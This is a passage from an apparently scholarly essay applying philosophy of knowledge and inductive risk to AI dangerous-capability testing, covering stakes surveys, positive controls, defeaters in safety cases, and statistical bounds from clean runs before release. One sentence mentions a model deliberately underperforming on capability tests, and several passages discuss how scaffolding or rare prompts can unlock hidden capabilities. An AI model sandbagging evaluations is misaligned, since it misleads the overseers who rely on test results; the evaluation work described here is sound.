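### Running a pilot while considering a release

A developer may also face two decisions at once, such as whether to continue a pilot and whether to release the model. Fantl and McGrath hold that the more demanding decision then sets the standard for both. On their view, the developer stops knowing that the model cannot do X as soon as it opens a release review. By the principle that connects knowledge with action, it can no longer rely on this claim for the pilot, so it should suspend the pilot. If it drops the release proposal, it knows the claim again and can restart the pilot. It could repeat this many times, paying for each suspension and learning nothing.

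The philosopher Baron Reed first made the objection using the example of an investor, and Langford defends it. A highly reliable broker says that a stock will rise, and the investor puts in a quarter of his savings, then another quarter. When the broker suggests investing everything, the stakes are so high that the investor no longer knows the stock will rise, and he sells. The broker then starts again, charging a fee each time. Fantl and McGrath reply that the investor may still know that the stock will *probably* rise, which could justify keeping much of his investment. Reed answers that the broker can take away this knowledge too, by offering a large bet on it.

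Bob Beddor defends the investor's behaviour as a rational response to changing evidence, comparing it to a case in which a bookmaker erases part of someone's memory between two bets. Langford objects that raising the stakes doesn't seem to erase any evidence. A sensible investor would keep what he has and buy no more, just as a sensible developer would keep the pilot running and not publish the weights.

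DeRose suggests handling such cases by saying how well someone knows something. The developer could write, "We know this well enough to run the pilot, but not well enough to publish the weights." Langford sees this kind of answer as a concession to contextualism, and thinks defenders of the link between knowledge and practical stakes should make it.

### What people say in surveys

Contextualists and subject-sensitive invariantists both support their views by claiming that ordinary speakers attribute knowledge when little is at stake and deny it when a lot is. Early surveys gave this claim little support. Wesley Buckwalter found no effect of stakes in 2010, and neither did Adam Feltz and Chris Zarpentine. Later reviewers disagree about whether a third study from that year, by Joshua May and colleagues, found one.

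Researchers have since used larger samples and better controls. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues gave 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries one of two versions of the bank story. Turri ran four experiments for *Epistemic Contextualism: An Idle Hypothesis* (2017). In *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism* (2019), Francis, Beaman and Hansen used six stories with four levels of stakes each, and repeated a study by Chandra Sripada and Jason Stanley, who had reported an effect of stakes.

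The table gives results from studies that changed the stakes but kept the character's evidence the same. Cramér's V runs from 0 to 1, and by the usual convention a value below 0.1 is less than a small effect. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Study | People | Question | Low stakes | High stakes | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | 3,530 who had understood the stakes | Is Bob's statement "I know the bank will be open" true? | 85% yes | 82% yes | V = 0.051 |
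| Rose and colleagues, stricter question | 3,522 of the same people | Does Bob know, or does he only think he knows? | 63% "knows" | 58% "knows" | V = 0.054 |
| Turri, third experiment | 202 | To answer truly, should Keith say "Yes, I do know"? (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 4.64 | d = 0.09 |
| Turri, fourth experiment | 99 | How strong must evidence be in order to know? (1 to 10) | 8.31 | 8.62 | Not significant |
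| Francis and colleagues, first experiment | 97 | Does the character know? (1 to 7) | – | – | None detected in any of the six stories |
| Francis and colleagues, repeat of Sripada and Stanley | 58 to 68 for each version | Does the character know? (1 to 7) | – | – | d = 0.46 in one of three pairs, none detected in the others |

The one clear effect in the table is less convincing because it appeared in a pair of stories where Sripada and Stanley had found no effect, and not in the two pairs where they had found one. Participants had also just rated the strength of the character's evidence, and in the pair with the effect they rated it as weaker when the stakes were high (d = 0.57), so they may have denied that the character knew because they thought the evidence was worse.

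DeRose prefers a different test, in which the character says "I know" in the low-stakes story and "I don't know" in the high-stakes one. Turri's first experiment used this design with 201 people, who tended to agree with both statements, as contextualists predict. But they also thought the high-stakes character had weaker evidence and was less likely to believe the bank would be open. Turri then gave 199 people two low-stakes stories that differed only in whether the character said "I know" or "I don't know". They agreed with the two statements about equally, at 4.58 and 4.49 out of 7. People seem to defer to what others say about their own minds, so their agreement with both statements is poor evidence that stakes matter.

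In Turri's third experiment, the stakes had a large effect on what people thought Keith should do but little effect on their answers about what he knew. The advice to skip the queue and come back the next day got an average rating of 5.00 when little was at stake and 3.00 when a lot was (d = 1.25). When the stakes were high, people apparently thought that Keith knew the bank would be open but should queue anyway, much as the surgeon knows which kidney to remove but should check anyway. A second story, about a flight, showed no such difference in advice, so the finding may not hold generally.

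### Asking how much evidence someone needs

Results differ when researchers ask how much evidence a character would have to collect. Ángel Pinillos asked how many times a student called Peter has to proofread a paper "before he knows that there are no typos". The median answer was 2 when typos hardly mattered and 5 when they mattered a great deal. Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer replied that the effect remains if "knows" becomes "believes", "guesses" or even "hopes". People may simply be saying how often Peter *has to* check.

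Francis and colleagues asked both kinds of question about the same stories. In one, a researcher called Elaine is making a vaccine from a checklist, and the consequences of a mistake range from one volunteer getting mild cold symptoms to 100 dying in pain. The level of stakes made no detectable difference to whether people thought she knew she was making the vaccine correctly. But when a separate group of 109 people said how often she would need to consult the checklist, their answers increased with the stakes up to the third level, where 15 volunteers would die. The other five stories gave broadly similar results.

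The wording also mattered a great deal. About 2% of answers were "never" when the question was how many times someone needs to check before she knows, compared with 22% when it was how many times she can check and still not know. A review form with the question "What would leave us still not knowing?" may therefore produce more scepticism than one with the question "What would be enough?", even if nobody has changed the standard.

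*A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (*Noûs*, 2025) later extended the comparison to 17 populations in 11 countries. It reports the same split, in which stakes had no effect when the evidence was fixed but did have an effect when people said how much evidence to seek. The paper attributes this split to a difference between people's beliefs about when to ascribe knowledge and what they do when they ascribe it.

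*Much at stake in knowledge* (Dinges and Zakkou, 2021) used a third method, which is closer to the release dispute. It asked people to imagine that they had claimed to know something and then learned that more depended on it. Higher stakes made them more inclined to take the claim back. *The Stakes Effect* (Shurakov, 2025) repeated the finding and extended it to claims about what other people know. A pilot team might likewise withdraw "We know" when it hears about the release. But someone who withdraws a claim may think it was false, or may just no longer want others to rely on it.

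Jackson argues that surveys with fixed evidence are bound to miss the effect, because people adopt the standard that suits a practical task when the task is real, near in time and matters to them or their friends. Bob's cheque meets none of these conditions. This explanation is plausible and fits the experiments with moving dots, but it is hard to test, since Jackson concedes that more surveys about fictional characters could do little to disconfirm it. None of these studies asked AI evaluators about a release they had to decide on.

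The surveys still count against DeRose in particular, because he says that the best grounds for contextualism come from how ordinary people use "know". As Turri points out, he can't easily appeal to philosophers' trained intuitions instead. But the surveys don't weaken the case for demanding more evidence before a release, because that case can be made without mentioning knowledge.

### Inductive risk

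In 1953, long before DeRose wrote about the bank, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to consider the stakes whenever they accept a hypothesis. Philosophers now call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting one inductive risk. The argument in his paper "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" runs roughly as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
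2. No evidence ever completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

One of Rudner's examples is close to a claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. We would want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before going ahead, that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur.

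For Rudner, the pilot team was entitled to accept "The model cannot do X" if the evidence was strong enough given the harm a mistake could do in a monitored pilot. The reviewer may refuse to accept the same hypothesis because a mistake would be much worse after a release. Harm to the public counts because it would be a consequence of the mistake, whoever holds the belief, so Rudner avoids the trouble subject-sensitive invariantists have in saying whose stakes to use.

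Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in 1956. In his view, scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on the probability. One hypothesis may be relevant to many decisions, and being wrong about it may matter more for some than for others. For example, a scientist can't choose one standard for accepting that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus that suits both giving it to children and giving it to animals. The testers in the running example have the same problem. If they accept "cannot" by the pilot's standard, the release reviewer can't use their verdict, and if they wait until they can accept it by the release's standard, they hold up a harmless pilot. They could avoid this by reporting a probability instead, such as a 2% chance that the model can do X.

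Rudner had already answered that anyone who reports a probability of 2% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 2%. Jeffrey's defenders can reply that being 2% confident of something isn't the same as accepting a statement about your confidence. This seems right about a person's state of mind, but it is less convincing about a number in a safety file, because somebody had to decide that the number was good enough to write down.

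Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer in 2000. She argued that scientists take such risks before they have any probability to report. Her example was research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting a borderline slide as showing a tumour risks needless regulation, while not counting it risks harm to people's health.

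Capability tests produce borderline cases too. Suppose that in 5 of the 300 runs the model completed four of the task's five steps before it stopped. The testers have to decide whether to count these runs as failures or partial successes. If they record 300 failures, they have already accepted some risk of missing a dangerous capability, and any probability they calculate from this figure is subject to the same risk. Jeffrey's advice is still useful, but the testers need to report both the probability and how they classified the runs.

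Isaac Levi objected in 1960 to a different part of the argument. He distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. Scientists who accept a hypothesis are trying to believe what is true, and their commitment to the rules of scientific inference determines how cautious they should be. The practical consequences of a mistake matter only when someone acts on the hypothesis. A tester could therefore accept, by the normal standards of research, that the model cannot do X and still oppose publishing the weights.

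This fits the surgeon and the people who thought Keith knew about the bank and should queue anyway. But somebody has to choose how much caution the rules of inference require, and a research community might reasonably choose differently if its mistakes could kill people. A safety case also differs from the inquiries Levi had in mind, because developers write it to support a decision. If it records only what the testers believe, it leaves out the judgement that the decision-maker most needs.

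Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. They may help decide how much evidence to demand, given the harm from each kind of mistake, but they may not replace evidence. A developer may point out that an overcautious test would keep a useful model from patients, but it may not treat the money it would make from a release as a reason to think that the model cannot do X. This distinction guards against reading Rudner's argument as permission for developers to believe whatever suits them on the grounds that delaying a release is also harmful.

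### Advice that does not depend on the meaning of "know"

The table shows how these views apply to the two files, assuming that the model cannot do X and that 300 failures are enough evidence to run the pilot but not to publish the weights.

| View | Pilot team: "We know it cannot do this" | Reviewer: "The team does not know this" | Publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | True | True | No |
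| Moderate fixed standard | True | False, but conveys something true | No |
| Strict fixed standard | False, but close enough for a pilot | True | No |
| Subject-sensitive invariantism | True | False, unless the team has to decide about the release too | No |
| Inductive risk | No verdict on "know"; the team could accept the claim for the pilot | No verdict on "know"; nobody should accept the claim for the release | No |

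The last column is the same all the way down, because everyone here lets the stakes affect whether to rely on a claim. They disagree about whether the stakes also affect what "know" means or who has knowledge. Advice that needs only the last column is therefore safe to follow without settling the philosophy:

- Whoever makes a new decision should judge afresh whether the evidence is good enough for it, and should not inherit an earlier "we know".
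- The file should give the test counts and the treatment of borderline runs separately from the conclusion.
- It should say who would suffer if the claim were false, and somebody answerable for that harm should decide how much evidence is enough.
- If a cheap test could change the decision, the developer should run it first.

Developers often can't foresee who will reuse a claim. The philosopher David Henderson argues that when information may spread widely, someone counts as knowing it only if they can rule out the errors that would matter to any community likely to use it, including those with the most at stake. A developer could adopt this as a policy, but it would then have to test every small pilot as if it were a release. Noting beside each claim which decision it is meant to support takes much less work.

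The views differ on whether the developer should correct the pilot file. The team's sentence was false when the team wrote it only if the standard for knowledge is strict and fixed. The developer can avoid the question by replacing "We know it cannot do this" with "The model failed all 300 attempts, which we judged sufficient for a monitored pilot." Rysiew, Stanley, Rudner, DeRose and the release reviewer could all accept the new sentence.

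## The possibilities of error a capability test must exclude

The pilot team can conclude from 300 failures that the model cannot do X only if it can exclude other explanations of the failures. On DeRose's account, these explanations are nearby worlds in which the team's belief is wrong. In each of them, the model can do X but the test misses it. A world where the test reveals the capability doesn't need to be excluded, because the team would see a success there and wouldn't believe that the model cannot do X.

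The test procedure stays the same across these possible worlds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how close a world is depends partly on the method someone used to form the belief. So the team has to ask whether the prompts, tools and scoring rules it actually used would have revealed the capability.

### Ways to miss a capability

The table lists six possibilities, roughly in order of how much would have to be different, from one that requires only bad luck to one that requires a new invention.

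| Possibility | How a capable model could fail all 300 attempts | Evidence that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky sample | It succeeds now and then, but not in these runs | Enough independent attempts to make unbroken failure improbable at the success rate in the claim |
| Weak prompting | The wording confused it or led it to refuse | Many different prompts by people trying hard to succeed, until new ones bring no improvement |
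| Missing tools | It needed a browser, a way to run code, or better scaffolding | Failure with every tool that the claim allows users to add |
| No fine-tuning | A little further training would have brought the capability out | Failure after training on good demonstrations, at the budget in the claim |
| Misleading proxy | It can reach the harmful result by a route that doesn't need the proxy skill | Specialists' failure to find a way round the proxy, and the model's failure on several different proxies |
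| Later improvements | Someone discovers a technique after the test | Failure on much easier versions of the task, and new tests while the developer can still withdraw the model |

If a model deliberately underperforms on a capability test, its failure does not show that it lacks the capability, unless the failure persists under training that would bring the capability out if the model had it.

The order depends on the test. If all 300 runs used the same badly worded prompt, a world with a better prompt is closer than the table suggests.

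Tools and scaffolding can greatly raise a model's score. The benchmark CyberSecEval 2 tests, among other things, whether a model can exploit buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that new scaffolding from a project called Naptime then raised the same model's score to 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim is really about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited the capability.

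Ruling out one possibility of error can take resources from ruling out another. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends small samples with intensive elicitation, in which people step in when an agent meets a CAPTCHA or a broken server. Nobody could do that by hand for hundreds of tasks. Ten such runs might be more useful than 300 automated ones for checking whether a model failed because it lacked tools, but they would make it much harder to rule out bad luck.

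The model may also succeed without anyone noticing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that evaluators can certify only what they can distinguish, and cites evidence that a benchmark score can change when a different judge scores the same answers. If a working solution looks like nonsense to the scorer, the scorer will record a failure. Testers can check for this by mixing known successes into the outputs to be scored.

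### Positive controls

Testers can check for multiple faults at once by running the whole procedure on a model known to have the capability. This is called a positive control. Laboratories do the same when they run a diagnostic test on a sample known to contain the virus.

Suppose the model known to have the capability succeeds in 60 of its 300 attempts. The procedure can then detect the capability in at least one model that has it, so the first model's 300 failures are some evidence that it lacks the capability. If the known model also fails every time, the first model's failures are very weak evidence, because a capable model would have produced the same results.

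Testing a model known to have the capability checks sensitivity directly, because testers can see whether their procedure detects the capability when it is present. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says the value of a null result depends on two rates: how often the procedure elicits harm from a model of elevated risk, and how often it does so from a model of acceptable risk. If the rates are equal, however high, a null result provides no evidence. So testers also need a negative control, a model known to lack the capability.

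The best positive control is a model only just above the capability threshold, because a model far above it may succeed despite clumsy prompts that would defeat a barely capable one. The control should also resemble the tested model, since a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. Even a good control can't show that a proxy tracks the dangerous task unless people know independently that the control can do the dangerous task too. It also can't rule out the possibility that techniques nobody has invented yet would reveal the capability in the tested model.

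For some capabilities, there may be no model suitable as a control. OpenAI has reported that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cyber capability, so Astra could serve as a control for cyber tests, though it may be too strong. Where no model is known to have a capability, testers could train a copy of their own model on the proxy task, or ask a human expert to attempt it through the same interface. An expert's success would show that the task is solvable and that the scoring works, but not that the prompts suit a language model.

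*Beware of Safety* gives a philosophical reason to care about such checks. Piller argues that epistemologists have confused a safe belief with a person who is safe from error. We want an inquiry to give us the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, and a safe belief needn't come from a method that would do that. Suppose someone believes, without testing, that a leaf-sorting program can't help build a weapon. The belief is safe, but the person might say the same of any program. In Piller's view, people are safe from error when they are sufficiently sensitive to the distinctions that matter.

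People will modify the model after it is tested, so the developer has a practical reason to want a safe belief that the model lacks the capability, meaning a belief that could not easily have been false. A positive control can show that the test detects the capability when it is present, but it doesn't measure how far the model is from having it.

### Lottery tickets and null results

Many philosophers think a possibility can be nearby without being probable, so a test that makes an error very unlikely may still not exclude it. Pritchard (2022), in *In defence of the modal account of legal risk*, uses the example of a lottery ticket. The odds against it are astronomical, but it would win if just a few coloured balls fell differently. The worlds in which it wins are therefore very close, and the belief that the ticket has lost, if it rests on the odds alone, isn't safe, however probable it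 is.

Someone who reads the result in a reliable newspaper can know that a lottery ticket lost. Yet the newspaper might misprint one result in 100,000, so it could easily be weaker evidence than the odds against winning. Pritchard thinks the newspaper is still the better basis for belief, because it would have printed a different number if the ticket had won.

Pritchard understands risk in the same way. In a compulsory lottery where the person drawn dies horribly, each person's chance of dying is tiny, but he considers everyone at high risk because so little would have to change for any of them to be chosen. He makes a similar point about a nuclear power station whose safety system rarely fails but has no backup. A backup would make a disaster less likely and also more remote, since more would have to go wrong.

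Language models resemble lotteries because they produce text by random sampling. If a model writes a working attack once in a million attempts, the next attempt will almost certainly fail, but a few differently chosen tokens may be enough to make it succeed. The belief that it will fail is therefore a lottery belief, like the belief that a ticket will lose. One lucky attempt wouldn't falsify the claim that the model succeeds in fewer than 1 attempt in 1,000, so that claim about a rate isn't a lottery belief.

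The same problem arises when the testers try to establish that rate from a sample. Suppose the true rate is above 1 in 1,000 but the testers happen to see only failures. More runs would make this improbable but, in one sense, not remote, because it would still take only an unlucky series of draws. If knowledge requires excluding every close world in which the testers are wrong, no sample could be large enough.

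*Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues that accounts of knowledge based on safe belief have trouble denying knowledge of lottery losses without also denying obvious cases of knowledge from experience. It also argues that Pritchard's solution fails. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues that the closeness of possible worlds has no epistemic advantage over probability. The nuclear example doesn't settle the matter, because a backup that fails independently also makes a disaster much less probable.

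Evaluators can use what is plausible on both sides. Probability is the right tool for guarding against an unlucky sample, and the team should run enough trials to make one unlikely. But a very small calculated chance of error is no reason to dismiss the other five possibilities, because the calculation takes the prompts, tools and proxy as given. It can be correct even if the model would have succeeded at once with a better prompt.

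### Measuring the distance to a capability

There is also no agreed way to measure how far a model is from a capability, and philosophers haven't supplied a general measure of distance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Williamson holds that we can't decide which cases are similar enough to matter without relying on our judgement about whether the person knows. His account and Sosa's allow no false belief in any close world, while Pritchard's allows a few in worlds that are close but not *very* close.

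One could measure how close a model is to showing a capability by the dollars of computing needed to bring it out, the hours of expert work, or the number of words to change in a prompt. These measures can conflict. Suppose one capability appears when the user adds a strange sentence that no one is likely to think of, and another appears after $5,000 of routine fine-tuning. The first is closer when measured by money but farther when measured by the ingenuity needed to bring it out.

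Attackers make it even harder to rule out error. Suppose a prompt that unlocks a dangerous capability would turn up once in a billion ordinary conversations. This is a remote possibility for ordinary users, but attackers deliberately search for such prompts, whereas a lottery draws numbers at random. Anyone who finds one can publish it for everybody to use.

The most useful measure for a safety case is therefore probably the effort a specified attacker would need. The claim parameters already limit this effort, for example to a budget and a period, so the developer can ask which possibilities fall within those limits and doesn't need a general theory of distance. The answer will still be an estimate. Pritchard distinguishes the actual level of risk from the best assessment of it on the available information. Testers only ever have the assessment, and even an excellent one can be badly wrong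 if the information has gaps.

### Defeaters in safety engineering

Safety engineers have a way to organise doubts that doesn't require any distances. They call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater, a term they share with philosophers. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, describe three kinds. Applied to the 300 failures, they would be:

- A rebutting defeater goes against the claim itself. Somebody has got the model to do X.
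- An undermining defeater goes against the evidence. The logs came from an older version of the model.
- An undercutting defeater goes against the inference. The model did fail 300 times, but with fine-tuning it would have succeeded.

Most of the possibilities in the table are undercutting defeaters. They leave the failures standing and give a reason why "cannot" might not follow.

Goodenough and colleagues apply the idea to a keypad on a medical device. The manufacturer wants to show that the markings are unambiguous, and its logs contain no user errors. This null result has familiar weaknesses, since there may have been too few trials, unusual users or unusual conditions. The manufacturer has dealt only with the doubt about too few trials. They record this as 1|3, read as "one out of three" and not as a fraction. The manufacturer has also dealt with three other doubts, one about the accuracy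 of the logs and two about a separate design review, so the total for the claim is 4|6.

On this approach, a successful test supports the claim only once someone says which doubt it removes. Counting the doubts removed is less useful, because a developer could split one doubt into five easy ones, remove them all and seem to have made great progress. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues care much more about which doubts remain than about the total.

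*Assurance 2.0* (2020) combines a positive argument for safety with a systematic search for defeaters, which are doubts about that argument. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain that as soon as a reviewer attaches a doubt to part of the argument, that part counts as unsupported, and so does everything that depends on it, up to the main claim. The developer then investigates. If the doubt proves justified, the developer must change the argument or the system, or openly accept the remaining risk as insignificant. If it proves unjustified, it stays in the file as a comment for later readers.

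The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. The idea comes from philosophers' attempts to define knowledge, but Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* uses it as a criterion for justification rather than knowledge, since guaranteeing truth would take omniscience. Engineers can therefore use it without deciding what "know" means. They still have to decide which doubts are credible, and a developer might reasonably treat a doubt as too far-fetched to matter for a pilot but serious enough to investigate before a release.

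Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried the method on the cyber inability template. In one part of their example, the developer promises to take the system offline within a day if the safety claim proves false, and cites a successful emergency drill. The defeater is that managers might not follow the drill under real pressure. The paper's checklist also covers proxy tasks. Developers who hope that a model is safe may pick tasks that are too hard, so they should consider easier ones.

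Because developers want their own case to succeed, the paper recommends challengers to look for faults in it, drawn first from the team, then from elsewhere in the company, and finally from outside. It cites an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely the template's defeaters were to hold up. They asked 50 instances of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. Seven of the eight defeaters came out between 62% and 73%, including the one that aggregated scores miss real capabilities, at 68%. Repeated runs gave similar figures, but 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, and the researchers had checked the method on general forecasting questions, not on safety cases. The figures are therefore a weak guide to how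 often such doubts are right. The paper's advice on which doubts to investigate first is more useful. It is based on how much each doubt could damage the argument, how likely it is to hold up and how much work it would take to resolve.

By this method, a safety case is incomplete until its developers have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. People can always think of another defeater, so someone has to decide when to stop. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reasons and assumptions behind each decision, especially a dismissal. In the pilot file, developers might write that they dismissed the lack of fine-tuning because pilot users cannot train the model. A release reviewer would then see that this reason doesn't apply to published weights.

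### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that any such list could be complete enough. Success at a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but failure doesn't set an upper bound on its capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as possible. Further training, new scaffolding or a new way of using the model might turn the failure into a success. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a task might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt. They consider this a fundamental limit of judging capabilities from observed behaviour, and don't think more thorough testing can remove it.

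The argument is strong against a claim that a model cannot do X under any conditions, since no test covers them all. But we can still rule out some capabilities in some models. We know from how a leaf-sorting program works that it can't plan a cyberattack, so we don't need to test it 300 times.

Barnett and Thiergart also allow an exception for misuse, where testers need to find only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could do. In principle, testers can do this if they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Testers may have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. But these advantages last only while the weights stay secure, and testers who can outdo amateurs may not outdo a state. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluations in 2024 fell well short of this condition. They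 see less hope for claims about a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester knew how to bring out.

Kaur defends null results more firmly. If a kind of harm is common enough, a modest-sized benchmark that yields no harmful outputs can certify its absence to a stated standard. For very rare harms, no benchmark of feasible size can. The sample must also represent the conditions of use, and success on it must generalise beyond its prompts. Neither requirement is likely to be met when an attacker searches for unusual prompts, so Kaur's result limits how often harm occurs under a given procedure but not what a better procedure could achieve.

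The two positions are closer than they look. After the new scaffolding appeared, the bounded claim that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in the original set-up was still true, but it didn't help anyone worried about attackers with a better set-up. To be useful, a bounded claim must cover what the attackers in question could do, and the developer has to argue that its own testers did at least as well.

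*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* uses "upper bound" in a weaker sense, for the best that agents can achieve under favourable conditions. Measuring this gives valuable early warning, but in Barnett and Thiergart's terms the best performance anyone has seen is still a lower bound on capability, because someone may do better later.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) accepts that providers can't establish how much capability other people will elicit from a model. It asks them to publish their results as lower bounds, with the elicitation conditions, and to test elicitation before a release they won't be able to control afterwards. It also concedes that this uncertainty is the best argument for restricting access to a model.

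The pilot team has a reasonable chance of supporting a bounded claim because its users have only prompts, 100 attempts each and three months, and the testers can try more than that. The release claim covers anything that anyone with $100,000 of computing could do over five years, including with techniques that don't exist yet. The developer could shorten the claim to one year, but it couldn't take the weights back afterward.

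## Turning a standard into sample sizes and error rates

Once the pilot team has done what it can about prompts, tools and the proxy task, it still needs two numbers to decide how many failures are enough. The limit p₀ is the success rate the model must stay below for the claim to be true. The error probability α (alpha) is the largest chance the team will accept of clearing a model whose success rate is p₀ or higher. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat establishing the absence of a capability as a one-sided test of this kind.

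The limit p₀ is one of the claim parameters, so a team that changes it is making a different claim. A team can make α stricter without changing the claim, because α belongs to the standard of evidence.

### From clean runs to an upper bound

Let p be the model's true chance of success on each attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is

Pr(no successes in n attempts) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

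The testers start by assuming the opposite of what they hope to show, namely that p is at least p₀. On that assumption, the chance of n straight failures is at most (1 − p₀)ⁿ. If this is no greater than α, they reject the assumption and conclude that p is below p₀. Setting (1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α and taking logarithms gives the number of clean runs they need:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀).

If they have already done n runs, they can solve for the success rate instead. The highest rate that the data don't reject is

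upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n).

If a model fails all 300 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is 0.99% at 95% confidence (α = 0.05) and 1.52% at 99% confidence (α = 0.01). Suppose the claim is that the model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. These results are enough to support the claim for the pilot team, which requires 95% confidence, but not for the release reviewer, who requires 99%. Both could still agree to a statement that reports the two bounds.

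Disagreements about standards alone are rarer than they might seem. In the earlier invented example, the pilot claim had a limit of 1 in 10 and the release claim a limit of 1 in 1,000. A model that succeeded 10% of the time would fail 300 times in a row in about 2 of every 100 trillion tests, so the pilot claim meets any sensible standard. A model that succeeded 0.1% of the time would fail 300 times in a row in 74% of tests, so the release claim fails any sensible standard. With those limits, the reviewer and the team disagree because they are considering different claims.

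The table gives the number of clean runs needed for various limits and standards.

| Limit p₀ | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

For small limits, n is close to −ln α / p₀. A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, but an α fifty times lower (0.1% instead of 5%) takes only 2.3 times as many. Meeting a stricter standard of evidence therefore takes few extra runs compared with supporting a stronger claim. To satisfy the reviewer about the 1% limit, the team would need another 159 clean runs.

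Chang (2026) points out in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* that no number of clean runs justifies saying that the success rate is zero. 95% confidence means that a team that always followed this rule would clear a model whose success rate is at or above the limit no more than one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit.

"95% confidence" is ambiguous because the interval can be one-sided or two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also uses the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, applying it to the chance that a model produces harmful output from one fixed prompt. The paper uses the two-sided form, which also guards against setting the lower bound too high and so replaces α with α/2. For 300 failures, the upper bound is then 1.22%, above the 1% limit. An absence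 claim needs only the upper bound, so the one-sided form is appropriate, but the testers should record in the file which form they used.

Their example also shows how narrowly such a bound can apply. The model produced no harmful outputs at one setting for sampling randomness and four at a higher setting. They then propose searching deliberately for a prompt's rare harmful outputs and adding up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the harm rate for that prompt. If the total is above p₀, the absence claim is false for that prompt, but a low total doesn't support the claim, because the search may have missed other harmful outputs.

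The upper bound also depends on what testers count as an attempt and as a success. If the model refused in 260 of the 300 runs, only 40 were attempts, and the upper bound at 95% confidence rises from 0.99% to 7.2%. If all 300 runs count as attempts, but the five in which the model completed four of the five steps count as successes, the bound is about 3.5%. A single success in 300 attempts would put the bound at 1.57%, and the team would then need 473 runs in total, with no further successes, to bring it back under 1%.

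### Choosing the limit from the number of attempts

A 1% limit looks strict until someone multiplies it by the number of attempts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the simple formula

expected failures of safety = number of queries × failure rate.

The pilot allows 50 users 100 attempts each, or 5,000 in all. If everyone used all their attempts on the dangerous task and the true success rate were just under 1%, about 50 attempts would succeed.

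Developers can work backwards from the number of attempts. Suppose attackers can make A independent attempts and the developer wants their overall chance of any success to be at most 5%. Then (1 − p₀)^A must be at least 0.95. Combining this with the condition for n at 95% confidence gives

n ≥ A × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58A.

The testers therefore need about 58 clean runs for every attempt that attackers can make. Covering one user with 100 attempts requires 5,841 runs, and covering all 50 users requires 292,020. Once the weights are public, only the attackers' budgets limit the number of attempts, A, so testers are unlikely to keep up just by doing more runs.

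Researchers have worked at this scale when the behaviour is easy to sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a preregistered procedure (one written down in advance) for about 700,000 samples. If the researchers find no new type of behaviour with ten or more examples, they conclude that no new type occurs in more than 0.00286% of samples. A type at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allow for up to ten new types, so the overall chance of error is 5%. The conclusion assumes that there are no more than ten new types and that the search finds every new type with at least ten examples. A larger sample wouldn't make either assumption true.

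### Letting the stakes set the threshold

The choice of 95% or 99% is a convention. Kaur derives a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes instead. The derivation compares two hypotheses, that the model is dangerous and that it is acceptable:

1. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one.
2. Releasing has the lower expected cost if the odds that the model is dangerous, given the test result, are at most 1/L.
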